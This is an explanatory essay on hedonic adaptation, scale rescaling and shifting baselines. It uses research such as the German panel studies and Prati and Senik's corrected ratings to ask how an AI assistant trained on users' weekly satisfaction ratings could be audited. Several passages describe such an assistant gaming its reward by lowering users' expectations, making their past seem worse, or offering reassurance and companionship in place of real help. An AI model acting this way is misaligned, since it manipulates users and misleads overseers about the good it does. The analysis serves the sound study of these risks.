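# Adaptation and shifting baselines in AI systems that optimize human wellbeing

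## Why satisfaction is a moving target for an AI system

A raise, a new flat or a chronic illness changes how a person feels, but part of the change often wears off. The person comes to expect the new situation and judges the next one by it. Children born into that situation have no earlier one to compare it with. Psychologists, economists and ecologists have studied parts of this for decades. It matters for artificial intelligence because a developer can train a system directly to increase its users' reported satisfaction. Those reports depend on both how users' lives are going and what they compare their lives with, and the system can influence either.

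Suppose several million people use a company's AI assistant every day for work, shopping, health questions and company in the evening. Each Sunday the assistant asks them a question from the European Social Survey, as reproduced in *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* (DeJonge, Veenhoven and colleagues, 2015): "All things considered, how satisfied are you with your life as a whole nowadays?" The answer, from zero (extremely dissatisfied) to ten (extremely satisfied), is the user's reported satisfaction, and the company trains the assistant to raise it. Some years later the average is 7, the same as at launch. The company can't tell from this average whether the assistant has done anybody any good. Users' lives may have stayed the same, or they may have become much better or much worse, and there are at least three ways they could have changed that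 much while the average stayed at 7.

### Three ways to stay at 7

The first reason is that feelings adapt. Suppose an assistant helps a user get a job with a shorter commute. Her conditions, meaning how her life actually is in the respects that matter, apart from how she rates it, improve and stay improved. She rates her satisfaction 8 all spring, but by winter she rates it 7 again, because the pleasure of getting home at five has faded. This fading is called hedonic adaptation. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, by Diener, Lucas and Scollon, compares it to the way people stop noticing a smell as the nose adjusts. Frederick and Loewenstein's *Hedonic Adaptation* (1999) applies the term to unfavourable circumstances as well as favourable ones. A user whose working hours get worse may drop to 5 and then return to 7 while the hours stay just as bad. The term applies only when the change in conditions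 lasts. If the commuter's rating falls back because the railway cut her train, that isn't adaptation, because her conditions have got worse again.

Much of this fading comes from a change in the reference point, the level of conditions that a person treats as normal and uses for comparison. A $40,000 salary pleases someone used to $30,000 but disappoints someone used to $50,000. Frederick and Loewenstein give the example of a man newly locked in a seven-foot cell. He is miserable because he still compares the cell with freedom, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once seven feet has become normal, he is happier, but he now badly wants the nine-foot cell. They count this renewed sensitivity to small differences among the benefits of adaptation, along with protection from the bodily damage that lasting fear or stress can do. They distinguish this shift from desensitization, in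 which all feelings grow duller and the prisoner stops caring about either cell. A weekly rating would not distinguish the two, even though the prisoner whose reference point had shifted would welcome a larger cell and the desensitized one would barely notice it.

A person may also have more than one reference point. Frederick and Loewenstein imagine a worker who earned $20,000 for six years and $50,000 for two, then moved to a department that paid her $40,000. They think she is more likely to compare her new pay with each of the earlier salaries at different times than with some figure in between.

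The second way is rescaling. The user feels better than she did at launch, and the improvement doesn't fade, but she changes what she means by a 7. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) describes two teachers who judge their pupils' work identically, but one grades generously and the other strictly. A person who rescales is like a teacher who switches from generous to strict grading between one year's exams and the next.

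The US National Academies' *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues* describes a woman who rates her chronic pain at 7 out of 10, then has kidney stones, which hurt far more, and afterwards rates the same chronic pain at 5. Her rating falls because she now uses the scale differently. By contrast, the same text describes a person with paraplegia whose score rises because their mood has actually improved, as wheelchair basketball takes the place of jogging. The National Academies acknowledge in a footnote that the woman's feeling may have changed too, since someone who has known worse pain may cope better with the old pain and so be less distressed by it.

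Some questions leave more room for rescaling than others. A common alternative to the Sunday question shows a ladder. *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) quotes a version with "the best possible life for you" at the top. If the assistant shows a user every evening how well other people live, her idea of the best possible life may grow, and she would then place an unchanged life on a lower rung. According to Prati and Senik, people who adapt become harder to satisfy as the world improves, while people who rescale become more satisfied and grade more strictly. Repeated ratings of seven could therefore reflect either adaptation or rescaling.

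The third way requires no change in any individual. Thirty years after launch, many of the first users have died or stopped using the assistant, and adults who grew up with it answer in their place. Shifting baseline syndrome, a term from fisheries science, describes how each generation takes the conditions of its youth as normal, so that long-run change goes unnoticed. On a residential street, for example, a grandmother played football, her daughter kept to the pavement, and her granddaughter, whose parents drive her to a sports hall, has never thought of the street as somewhere to play. Only the grandmother could report the whole loss, and nobody is asking her. If people came to see their friends half as often over those thirty years because the assistant was easier company, the first users might have rated their lives lower as a result. Their children would sincerely rate a life with few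 visits at 7, and might mean the same thing by 7 as their parents did.

### The hedonic treadmill

The best-known account of why satisfaction returns to its earlier level is an essay by the psychologists Brickman and Campbell (1971), *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*. They borrowed from research on perception, where Harry Helson had proposed that a lifted weight feels heavy or light by comparison with the weights a person has lifted before. Luhmann and Intelisano (2018), in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, explain how the argument applies to happiness. An event gives pleasure if it is better than what the person is adapted to, and pain if it is worse. It also shifts the standard by which the person judges later events, so the same event has less effect the next time and the person gradually returns to neutral. Lasting satisfaction would take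 an unending supply of new and better things, and Brickman and Campbell called the pursuit of it a hedonic treadmill.

In Brickman and Campbell's theory, people compare their present with their past, one part of their lives with another, and themselves with other people. They considered the last comparison especially powerful. A salary higher than last year's can still disappoint if colleagues earn more.

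They concluded that policies meant to make a population happier would fail, because people would adapt to whatever the policies achieved. National happiness averages later seemed to support this by staying flat for long periods, a pattern economists call the Easterlin paradox. They also thought an individual could escape the treadmill only by giving up evaluative judgments altogether. And because a low standard makes almost everything pleasant, they inferred that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood" (quoted in Luhmann and Intelisano) and who thinks back to it from time to time.

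Designers shouldn't assume that all this is literally true. Diener and colleagues revised the theory on five points. For example, the level people return to is usually above neutral, and it can change. The remark about childhood still matters to designers, because an assistant that brought up each user's worst year on Sunday morning might raise the rating without improving anything in the user's life.

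### What else the company could measure

A company that distrusted its Sunday question could ask a different one or look directly at people's lives. The survey guidelines of the OECD (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, divide subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. They treat subjective wellbeing as one part of a broader wellbeing that also includes income, health, safety and social connections. Which of these a designer should use depends partly on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which is a philosophical question.

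Affect is momentary feeling, and surveys capture it best when they ask about a short, recent period, such as the past day. It suits hedonism, the theory that a life goes well to the extent that it is pleasant. Judging a whole life this way means adding up the pleasantness of many moments. The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook section on machines aimed at human wellbeing, repeats Paul Bloom's estimate that a seventy-year life contains about half a billion waking moments of three seconds each. For a hedonist, adaptation is a real loss rather than a measurement error, because if the pleasure of the shorter commute has gone, that much of the benefit has gone too. By the same reasoning, an assistant that made the user equally cheerful about a long commute would have done her just as much good, which many people find hard to accept.

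Life satisfaction, which the Sunday question measures, is a person's own judgment of their life as a whole. (Some researchers use "happiness" to mean the same thing. Others, as DeJonge and colleagues note, think answers about happiness depend more on emotion and answers about satisfaction more on economic conditions.) It suits theories on which a person's own standards determine how well their life goes, especially the preference theory, which holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. But the fit is loose, because people can be satisfied when they haven't got what they want. For example, a user who wants her savings to be safe may answer 8 the week after a thief has emptied her account, if she hasn't checked it yet.

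Objective conditions fit the theory of objective goods, which the AI Safety Book explains as the view that friendship, knowledge or achievement can be good for people whether or not they enjoy or want it. On this view, a life devoted to one's community might be better than a happier one spent counting blades of grass. An auditor can often learn about conditions by asking people. The OECD guidelines point out that a person's reported income describes something observable, so it does not count as subjective wellbeing just because the person reported it. Adaptation does not change how many hours someone sleeps. But someone has to decide which conditions count and how much weight each gets, perhaps over the objections of the people concerned.

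Eudaimonia, the sense that one's activities are worthwhile and that one is competent and autonomous, doesn't fit neatly into either category. Autonomy appears on many lists of objective goods, but the survey question measures only whether people feel autonomous, and a person can come to feel that way with less actual autonomy.

### How ratings train a system

Suppose the company keeps the Sunday question and uses the weekly rating as the reward, the number that training is meant to increase. The assistant writes hundreds of replies for each rating, so engineers would probably use past data to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rating that will follow a conversation. The policy is the assistant itself, considered as a rule for choosing what to write or do in each situation. During training, the policy produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm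 adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more probable. The optimization horizon is how far ahead the score counts, such as to the end of the conversation, to next Sunday, or over a whole year of Sundays. With a one-week horizon, a treat on Saturday scores as high as a lasting improvement that feels equally good at first. With a one-year horizon, the lasting improvement scores higher, but so does anything the assistant writes in January that leaves the user easier to please until December.

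More often, developers ask people to compare two replies instead of rating their lives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual assumption that people mostly choose what they value more. Formally, the probability of choosing option c is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility multiplied by β, or P(c) ∝ exp(β·E[U(c)]). When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the person picks the best option more reliably. Engineers then infer a reward function that would explain the choices. One of the paper's objections is that aligning a system with such a function assumes people's preferences are static.

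That objection also applies to the Sunday ratings. The AI Safety Book discusses "wellbeing functions" that give a number to any situation described in words, such as −6 for touching a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger. Nearly everyone in any decade would rate an electric shock about the same, but their ratings of "you see a friend once a month" would depend on what they are used to. If engineers fit a reward model only to the first year's ratings, it keeps the reference points of that year's users. If they refit it every year, it follows changes in users' standards, including changes the assistant caused.

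### The designer's two questions

A baseline here is the standard a designer or auditor chooses for measuring whether a system made lives better or worse. (Psychologists also use the word for a person's usual level of happiness, which is a different meaning.) For the system's baseline, the company could judge its users' present lives by the standards they held at launch, by those they hold now, or by those they would have held if the assistant had never existed. The choice may change the verdict if users now see their friends half as often as before.

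An AI system can score higher by lowering people's standards, even if nobody at the company intends it and the assistant has no plan to do so. Suppose a tenant complains about her flat, and the assistant answers that hardly anyone her age owns a home. On Sunday her flat is no better, but she hopes for less and her rating is a little higher, so training makes such replies more common. A training objective contains an influence incentive when changing the person is the best way to score well. The AI Safety Book describes the risk of a cruder route to a high score, wireheading, in which a machine produces pleasure directly with a drug or an electrode in the brain. Most people would recognise that and refuse it. Lowered hopes are harder to object to, since a good friend might have told the tenant the same thing and been right.

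If a company scores an AI assistant by the standards users hold at the time, the assistant can raise its score by lowering those standards. Scoring by the standards users held in the launch year removes that gain, but a user who has thought hard about her life and come to want less from it is then recorded as a failure.

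## Estimating how far and how fast people adapt

Suppose the assistant shortens ten thousand users' commutes, and their average rating rises from 7 to 8 but is back at 7 two years later. To tell whether the gain wore off or something else in their lives got worse, the company needs an estimate of how much of the gain should have faded by then.

Luhmann and Intelisano set out the formula that Frederick and Loewenstein proposed for this:

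AL(t) = a·X(t−1) + (1 − a)·AL(t−1)

X stands for the person's conditions, AL (short for "adaptation level") for their reference point, and a for the adaptation rate, the share of the gap between the two that closes in one period. If a is 0.5 a year, an eighth of the gap is left after three years. If a is 0.2, about half is left. A second formula gives the feeling that results:

u(t) = c + f(X(t) − AL(t))

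The constant c covers whatever is good or bad about a situation apart from any comparison. Luhmann and Intelisano's example is a new romance, which feels good however many came before it. The function f is steep near the reference point and flatter further away, so a person may keep more than half the pleasure after half the gap has closed. Once the whole gap has closed, only c remains. Adaptation to the shorter commute is therefore full if getting home at five has no value apart from comparison, and partial if it has some.

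A designer needs more than two surveys to estimate separately how fast and how far people adapt. If the commuters' gain has shrunk from one point to half a point after a year, they may be halfway to losing all of it, or they may already have lost as much as they ever will. A third survey a year later would help distinguish these cases, because in the first the gain should be down to roughly a quarter of a point.

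### Lottery winners and accident victims

The best-known evidence for full adaptation comes from a study that interviewed people only after the event. *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978) compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 controls. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average, the controls at 3.82 and the accident victims at 2.96.

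The accident victims in this study were less happy than the controls, though people often remember the study as showing that they were as happy as everybody else. Diener and colleagues calculate that the victims were about 0.75 standard deviations below the controls, which most psychologists would call a large difference, and later reviews of spinal cord injury also found moderate to large differences. Brickman and colleagues were surprised that the victims' average was above the midpoint of the scale. Diener and colleagues reply that this surprise is better evidence of how badly people predict one another's feelings than of adaptation.

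The result for the winners is also weak because, with 22 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest lasting gain. No one knew how happy the groups had been beforehand, either. Clark, Diener and colleagues (2008), in *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction*, suggest that outgoing people may be more likely to do things that cause spinal injuries. If so, the victims may have started out happier than the controls and lost more than the comparison shows.

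### Following people through life events

Clark and colleagues did have earlier ratings. The German Socio-Economic Panel asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10, and the study used more than 130,000 answers from 1984 to 2003. For unemployment, it estimated this equation:

LS(i,t) = α(i) + β·X(i,t) + θ0·U0(i,t) + θ1·U1(i,t) + … + θ5·U5(i,t) + ε(i,t)

LS is the life satisfaction of person i in year t. U0 equals 1 if the person is in their first year of unemployment and 0 otherwise, U1 does the same for the second year, and so on up to U5, for five years or more. X stands for other influences, such as age, health, income and marital status, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The θs should all be about equally negative if unemployment lowers life satisfaction by the same amount each year, but the later ones should be closer to zero if people adapt.

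The term α is each person's own usual level, and it accounts for selection. Unhappy people are more likely to become unemployed and happy people are more likely to marry, so comparing the unemployed with everybody else would mix up cause and effect. Including α means the equation compares each person's unemployed years with their other years. To measure anticipation, Clark and colleagues ran a second regression on whether the event would happen within the next year, the year after, and so on up to four years ahead.

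The table gives some of their estimates in points on the 0–10 scale, with men first and women second. Many of the smaller ones are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Event | Year before | First year | Third year | Five years or more | Adaptation, according to Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −0.27 / −0.23 | −0.76 / −0.53 | −0.59 / −0.34 | −0.52 / −0.15 | Little for men, some for women after four years |
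| Marriage | +0.32 / +0.20 | +0.31 / +0.39 | +0.02 / −0.01 | −0.08 / −0.16 | Full |
| Divorce | −0.49 / −0.02 | −0.07 / −0.05 | +0.21 / −0.05 | +0.56 / +0.30 | Full |
| Widowhood | −0.14 / −0.53 | −1.02 / −1.02 | −0.27 / 0.00 | +0.31 / +0.32 | Full |
| Birth of a child | +0.10 / +0.20 | +0.06 / +0.18 | −0.16 / −0.20 | −0.06 / −0.05 | Full |
| Layoff | −0.16 / −0.14 | −0.25 / −0.14 | +0.01 / +0.08 | +0.06 / 0.00 | Full |

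Unemployment is the exception, since men in their fifth year without work were no more satisfied than men in their first. The figures in the table understate the loss because the regression compares unemployment with time spent outside the labour force, for example in education. Men were about one point less satisfied in their first year of unemployment than in their years in work. The women's apparent recovery after five years rests on only 33 observations. Clark and colleagues counted only people who were still unemployed, so that finding a job wouldn't be mistaken for adapting to unemployment.

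It isn't clear how well these numbers apply to other people and other times. In the same panel, Luhmann and Eid's *Does it Really Feel the Same?* (2009) found that satisfaction falls with repeated unemployment, which suggests that people become more sensitive to it. With divorce, however, satisfaction was higher the second time than the first. A newer German analysis, reported in PsyPost's *Happiness and life events*, found "relatively small and transient decreases" after unemployment. The drops were larger in the 1990s and early 2000s, when far more Germans were out of work. A designer who used an adaptation rate from those years might overestimate how long today's unemployed users will stay unhappy.

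Widowhood caused the biggest drop, a full point, most of which had disappeared after two years. But Diener and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the same panel, by the same four researchers as *Lags and Leads*, in which recovery took about eight years and was not quite complete. The results may differ partly because the two analyses compared widowhood with different baselines. The 2008 regressions include a separate coefficient for being married, so when the estimated effect of widowhood returns to zero, a widow is about as satisfied as the model predicts she would be if she had never married. She may still be less satisfied than she was with her husband.

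Estimates for divorce have a similar problem. Men's satisfaction was already lower four years before a divorce, and their usual level is calculated partly from those bad years. Some of the half-point gain five years after the divorce may only mean that they were happier than at the end of the marriage.

Marriage can have a lasting benefit even though it looks like the clearest case of full adaptation. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* describes work by Richard Lucas on German and British panels in which the boost from marrying disappeared within a couple of years. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a later study, by Yap, Anusic and Lucas, that matched people who married with similar people who didn't. The married group's satisfaction returned to where it had started, but the unmarried group's declined over the same years, so marriage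 had kept people above the level they would otherwise have fallen to. An auditor could similarly miss an AI assistant's lasting benefit by comparing users' ratings only with those at launch and ignoring the no-AI counterfactual, which is how users' lives and standards would have developed without the assistant.

Lucas followed people in two national panels for an average of seven years before they became disabled and seven years after. According to Diener and colleagues, he found very little adaptation. People certified as 100% disabled were 1.20 standard deviations less satisfied than they had been before. Like all the results here, this assumes that people kept using the rating scale in the same way.

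### What money changes

Lottery prizes come closer to an experiment, because chance decides who wins and nobody can anticipate a win. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compared Swedish winners of large prizes with matched controls. The winners were more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, and the difference showed no sign of shrinking. This is much better evidence than Brickman's study of 22 winners, and it suggests that people don't fully adapt to a large sum of money.

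The money had significantly smaller effects on happiness and mental health. SOFI's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life but not necessarily happier*, a summary from the Stockholm University institute where Lindqvist works, lists the questions. People answered one question about how happy they were and another about how satisfied they were with their lives, "all in all". They also rated their health, finances, home, friends and leisure separately. Greater satisfaction with their finances seemed to explain an important part of the lasting gain.

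Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Most events affected how people judged their lives more strongly and consistently than how they felt. After the birth of a child, judgments and feelings move in opposite directions, according to Luhmann and Intelisano. The company therefore can't apply an adaptation rate from its Sunday question to a question about yesterday's mood. It also can't guess the rate from how good or bad an event sounds, because Luhmann and colleagues found that desirability didn't explain the differences between events.

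### Differences between people

The average response to an event can be a poor guide to how any one person will respond. Diener and colleagues report that in the German data on marriage, lasting changes in satisfaction varied between people almost as much as their initial satisfaction did. Some people were still happier many years later, while others had become permanently less satisfied, so the average change was near zero. People who were less satisfied to begin with tended to benefit more, perhaps because the others already had plenty of company and support. Over seventeen years, about a quarter of the panel moved significantly away from their early level of satisfaction, whatever the cause.

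Doré and Bolger (2018), in *Population- and Individual-Level Changes in Life Satisfaction Surrounding Major Life Stressors*, studied divorce, the death of a spouse and unemployment. They tested a model with an average response and a continuous spread around it, rather than sorting people into types such as resilient and vulnerable. A company could likewise estimate an adaptation rate for each user, pulling the estimate towards the average when that user has given few ratings. It would also need separate rates for different parts of life. In an Australian panel that Diener and colleagues analysed, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage correlated at only 0.48, so one accounted for at most a quarter of the variation in the other.

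Because the company asks its question every week, it can time answers relative to an event more precisely than the panels can. In an annual survey, "the first year of widowhood" can mean a week or eleven months after the death. *Zooming in on Life Events* (2012) compared life satisfaction using events dated to within three months and to within twelve. The closer dating showed adaptation more clearly, especially after bad events. But a company that asked every week for six months and then stopped would learn a lot about the early drop without learning whether it lasted. Luhmann and Intelisano's ideal study would measure people several times before the event and several times long afterwards, and would include a matched control group.

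### How people adapt

If a man loses most of his hearing at fifty and three years later rates his life at 7 again, several different things could have brought the rating back.

He may have habituated, as people do to a smell, so that he seldom notices the ringing in his ears even though it is as loud as ever. He may also have found ways of coping, such as turning on captions and learning to read lips. Or he may judge his situation differently, perhaps because he has decided that concerts mattered less to him than he used to think, or has come to see deafness as part of who he is. The people around him may have adapted too, with his friends now facing him when they speak and his employer moving him to a quieter room.

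Diener and colleagues say it is unclear whether people adapt through an automatic process that coping modifies, or whether adapting and coping are the same thing. They think the large differences between people count against a purely automatic process, since optimism, for example, doesn't change the level at which body temperature settles. They also cite evidence that people who reappraise a bad situation tend to feel better than people who suppress their feelings about it.

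An assistant could help the man in any of these ways, or it could imitate the help in a way that raised his rating without doing him much good. To help him habituate, it could stop bringing up the ringing, but it could also keep him so entertained that he ignored a new symptom he ought to show a doctor. It could find him a lip-reading class, or tell him that nothing more can be done. It could talk through what he misses about music and whether he still wants it, or remind him every evening that other people have it worse. It could help him explain to his friends how to talk to him, or it could take their place because it always speaks clearly.

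Training with a short optimization horizon would tend to favour the imitations, because a lip-reading class takes months and may be discouraging at first, while a reassuring message can improve the next Sunday's rating. An auditor could look for the difference by recording what the man can now do, whom he sees and how he manages when the assistant is unavailable. Opponent-process theory, an older account that Luhmann and Intelisano describe, gives another reason to check how he manages without the assistant. It predicts that when something pleasant stops, people briefly feel worse than before it began, like a couple who miss each other after a date. A user who has chatted with the assistant every evening might have a bad week if the service went down, even if the evenings had become ordinary.

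A designer may also want to slow adaptation to good changes. According to a model that Luhmann and Intelisano review, people enjoy an improvement for longer if it brings varied experiences and they take time to appreciate them. For example, someone who spends a raise only on restaurant dinners would get used to it sooner than someone who spends it on many different things. A short study found initial support for the model.

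### Why people might adapt at all

If adaptation only made people harder to please, it would be odd that it is so common. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, used simulations to test whether it could help an agent learn. Their agents tried out actions and learned which ones paid. The researchers judged each agent by the objective reward it collected, such as food, but trained it on a subjective reward, f:

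f = w1·r + w2·(r − Q(s,a)) + w3·(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward the agent has just received, and Q(s,a) is its current estimate of the value of action a in situation s, including later rewards. The second term is therefore reward minus expectation. The third is reward minus an aspiration level, ρ, which the researchers set. After each step, the agent moves Q(s,a) part of the way towards f plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. The weights w1, w2 and w3 run from 0 to 1, and the researchers searched for the combination that produced the most objective reward. They treated f as the agent's happiness at that moment, but acknowledged that real happiness is more complicated.

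The first environment was a grid of 49 squares with walls, some food worth +1 and a few poisoned squares worth −1. Once an agent found the food, it could stay there. Over 2,500 steps, agents that learned only from objective reward collected 1,322 on average, and agents that learned only from comparison with an aspiration level collected 2,097. A simpler version, a corridor of four squares with food at the far end, shows why. With an aspiration of 0.95, each empty square gives the agent −0.95, so the squares it has visited soon look worse than unvisited ones, which still have a value of zero. The agent therefore keeps going until it reaches the food. An agent that learns only from objective reward gets zero on every empty square and wanders back and forth.

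Expectations helped when the food moved every 1,250 steps. Agents using objective reward alone collected 840, those using expectations alone 1,483, those using comparison alone 2,669, and those using both expectations and comparison 2,846. An agent that enjoys the food just as much on every visit comes to value that square at up to 100 in the corridor version, and is slow to leave after the food has gone. For an agent with both expectations and an aspiration, the value settles at about 1. This agent no longer enjoys the food much, so it leaves sooner.

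In most environments, the agents that collected the most objective reward were moderately unhappy. The clearest example was a set of ten slot machines whose average payouts kept drifting. Raising the aspiration level at every step worked best, bringing in 34,609, compared with 32,220 for an agent using objective reward alone. But the agent's subjective reward kept falling, because its aspirations rose faster than its winnings.

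When all ten machines paid nearly the same, aspirations made agents unhappy without helping them choose better. On the drifting machines, a fixed aspiration did worse than none, at 30,880. In a larger grid with food harder to find, comparison on its own could make agents avoid the food. In one version, eating sent the agent back to the start, which it had come to value very negatively after many disappointing visits. One agent learned to take three steps to food one step away. Adding expectations prevented this, because an agent that expects the start to be terrible is pleasantly surprised when it is merely empty. Lowering the aspiration level by a tenth halfway through also helped.

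These results don't show that people need to be dissatisfied to do well. The agents were simple learners that otherwise explored mostly by making occasional random moves. On slot machines with fixed, well-separated payouts, a standard algorithm that tracks its own uncertainty collected 4,876, while the best agent with aspirations collected 4,796. Dubey and colleagues also chose the aspiration levels themselves, whereas people get many of theirs from one another.

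Even so, low aspirations had a drawback. An agent with an aspiration of −0.1 receives a small positive reward for visiting an empty square, so it has little reason to leave and will most likely never find the food, yet it is very happy by Dubey and colleagues' measure. A tenant whose assistant has talked her out of looking for a better flat may be in a similar position.

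## Telling a changed feeling from a changed use of the scale

In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin observed that national happiness had stayed flat although incomes had risen. This is called the Easterlin paradox because, at any one time, richer people report more satisfaction than poorer people, and richer countries more than poorer ones. A company faces the same puzzle if it has spent years improving its users' lives and their average satisfaction rating is still 7.

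Economists disagree about whether the averages are flat. According to Prati and Senik, the Gallup World Poll shows flat trends in most rich countries and in India and Bangladesh, but not in Central and Eastern Europe or China. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025), a working paper from Oxford's Wellbeing Research Centre, counts China among the countries where researchers have documented the paradox. The American average was 0.7 points higher in 2008 than in 1959, but it rose mainly when one survey replaced another, and none of the three surveys shows a clear trend. A company that reworded its Sunday question halfway through would have the same trouble interpreting its averages.

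### Two explanations for the same numbers

Prati and Senik write the two main explanations as equations. On the treadmill account:

LS(t) = f(h(c(t), R(t)))

On the rescaling account:

LS(t) = f(h(c(t)), R(t))

Here c stands for a person's conditions, R for their reference point, h for how satisfied they actually feel, and LS for the rating they give. The reporting function f turns the feeling into a rating. The reference point affects the feeling itself in the treadmill equation, but only the rating in the rescaling equation.

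If conditions and reference points rise together, both equations can produce a steady rating of 7. Collecting more ratings won't show which equation is correct, because even a company with ten million users observes only LS, and any series of ratings that fits one equation also fits the other.

The two explanations have different consequences for training. Suppose the assistant finds a tenant a better flat, and her rating rises to 8 and then returns to 7. If she is on a treadmill, her later ratings are accurate, because the pleasure has gone. If she has rescaled, she is still happier than before, but a system trained on her ratings isn't rewarded for the lasting improvement. Now suppose the assistant instead persuades her to expect less of her current flat. Training reinforces this persuasion under either explanation, but she feels better about the flat only if the treadmill explanation is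 right. If she has rescaled, she feels the same and just gives higher ratings.

### A remembered 6

Asking people how satisfied they were in the past gives the auditor one more rating. Suppose a user rates her life at 7 both in 2015, when the assistant launches, and in 2020. In 2020 the company also asks how satisfied she was in 2015, and she answers 6.

She may remember 2015 accurately but be rating it by her present standards. She would now give a 6 to a life she used to give a 7, so her present 7 would have been about an 8 on the old scale. In that case, her life feels about a point better than it did at launch, and the Sunday ratings don't show the improvement.

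Or her memory may be wrong. Easterlin thought that people asked about past satisfaction recall their circumstances rather than the feeling, and judge those circumstances by what they expect today. The user remembers a smaller salary, assumes she can't have been very happy on it, and answers 6, although she was as satisfied then as she is now. In that case five years with the assistant have left her feeling no better.

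The company could therefore report a gain of one point or no gain from the same three answers. If she had remembered 2015 as an 8, rescaling would mean she had lost a point that the ratings didn't show, and faulty memory would mean she was idealising the past. A company that waited to see the answers before settling on an explanation could always choose the one that flattered its product. Training the assistant on the corrected score would also be risky, because the assistant could raise the score by making 2015 seem worse than it was.

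People sometimes change what the steps of a ladder mean. Fabian describes a study of Tongans who applied to move to New Zealand, which chose about one applicant in ten by lottery. Two to five years later, the migrants had higher real incomes than the people who had stayed behind. Researchers showed both groups a ladder with the poorest people at the bottom and the rich at the top. The migrants placed themselves no higher than the people in Tonga did, although they placed themselves 0.75 steps above where they thought they had stood before moving. The more likely explanation is that living among richer people had changed their idea of "rich". Fading pleasure is not an obvious explanation, because the question was about wealth.

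### Correcting fifty years of American ratings

Prati and Senik assume that rescaling explains the gap between remembered and original ratings, apart from a small memory error, and work out what would follow. In their model, the bottom of the scale sits at some level of feeling, k, and each step covers an amount of feeling, d:

LS = (h − k) / d

At the start, the bottom of the scale, k, is 0 and the width of each step, d, is 1. If the steps later widen to 1.1, someone who would have rated their feeling 8 on the original scale rates it 7.3. If the whole scale instead moves up by 2, they rate it 6. One remembered rating can't determine both k and d, so Prati and Senik hold one of them fixed at a time. If they assume the step width hasn't changed, they subtract the remembered rating from the old one and add the result to today's rating. If they assume the bottom hasn't moved, they multiply today's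 rating by the old rating divided by the remembered one.

They also allow for a constant memory error. To estimate it, they interviewed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, assuming that nobody's standards would change much in that time. On average, people remembered their earlier rating as 0.12 points lower than it had been. Adding 0.12 to the user's remembered 6 makes it 6.12, and her 7 in 2020 becomes 7.88 with constant steps or 8.01 with a fixed bottom.

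Prati and Senik built their long American series from a 1959 survey by the psychologist Hadley Cantril and later Gallup polls. In each survey, a representative sample placed their present life and their life five years earlier on a ladder. In 1959, the average rating for the present was 6.58. In 1964, a new sample rated the present 6.81 on average but remembered 1959 as 5.92. Over the whole period, Americans rated the present an average of 0.74 points above the past, although their ratings of the present hardly rose from one survey to the next.

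Chaining these gaps together across ten five-year periods gives a corrected series called the M-LINE. If the bottom of the ladder is held fixed, the average American in 2008 would have scored 17.2 on the 1959 ladder, about two and a half times the starting level. If the steps are held constant instead, satisfaction roughly doubled. Income per person almost tripled over the same years, so the Easterlin paradox disappears in both cases.

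The result depends heavily on the memory correction, because the series applies it nine times. In the constant-step version, each additional 0.1 points of memory error would reduce the total rise by almost a point. Prati and Senik tried errors of up to 0.6, and the series still rose. But they assume that the error is the same size after five years as after two weeks, and Easterlin's explanation gives a reason to doubt this. A person's circumstances hardly change in two weeks, so someone who judges old circumstances by present expectations will get the answer nearly right. After five years, the same habit could produce a large error. To check the assumption, Prati and Senik asked 557 people in Britain to recall their income bracket from one and two years earlier, and the average error was the same for both. That test can't settle the matter, because income is a circumstance that people can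 remember without reconstructing how they felt.

### Flat ratings in a pandemic and a war

The correction can also go downwards. In Germany, average life evaluation rose by about 0.2 points in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. But when a German panel asked people in 2022 to rate each of the previous few years, they rated 2020 lower than the years before it. In France, people's ratings in 2020 were among the highest since the survey began in 2016. Prati and Senik estimate that the French scale moved down by 0.23 points that year, whereas it normally moves up by about 0.12 a year, and that satisfaction actually fell. They attribute the shift in the scale to people imagining a more modest best possible life than usual during lockdown.

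Ukrainians gave the same average rating in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. After correction for changed use of the scale, their satisfaction had dropped by about two points. If the steps stayed the same size, the best possible life in 2023 corresponds to only the eighth step of the 2018 ladder. Ukrainians might instead have adapted to the war and come to idealise the peace before it. Most readers will doubt that they felt as well as before, but that doubt rests on common knowledge about war, not on the ratings alone. An auditor of an AI assistant may have no such outside knowledge. If the assistant slowly made its users' lives worse and also narrowed their idea of what a life could be, their ratings might also stay the same.

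### Does the corrected series measure anything real?

Prati and Senik tested whether their index reflects changes in people's lives more closely than ordinary ratings do. In German data from the 1980s, events such as marriage, childbirth and job loss explained 1.1% of the variation in year-to-year changes in ratings, compared with 1.5% for the corrected index with a fixed bottom and 2.2% for the version with constant steps. In a British online panel of 990 people, a different list of events explained 2.8% of the variation in ratings and at least 10% in both corrected versions. Changes in the index also correlated more strongly with people's own statements about whether they felt better or worse than a year earlier, at 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.34 for ordinary ratings.

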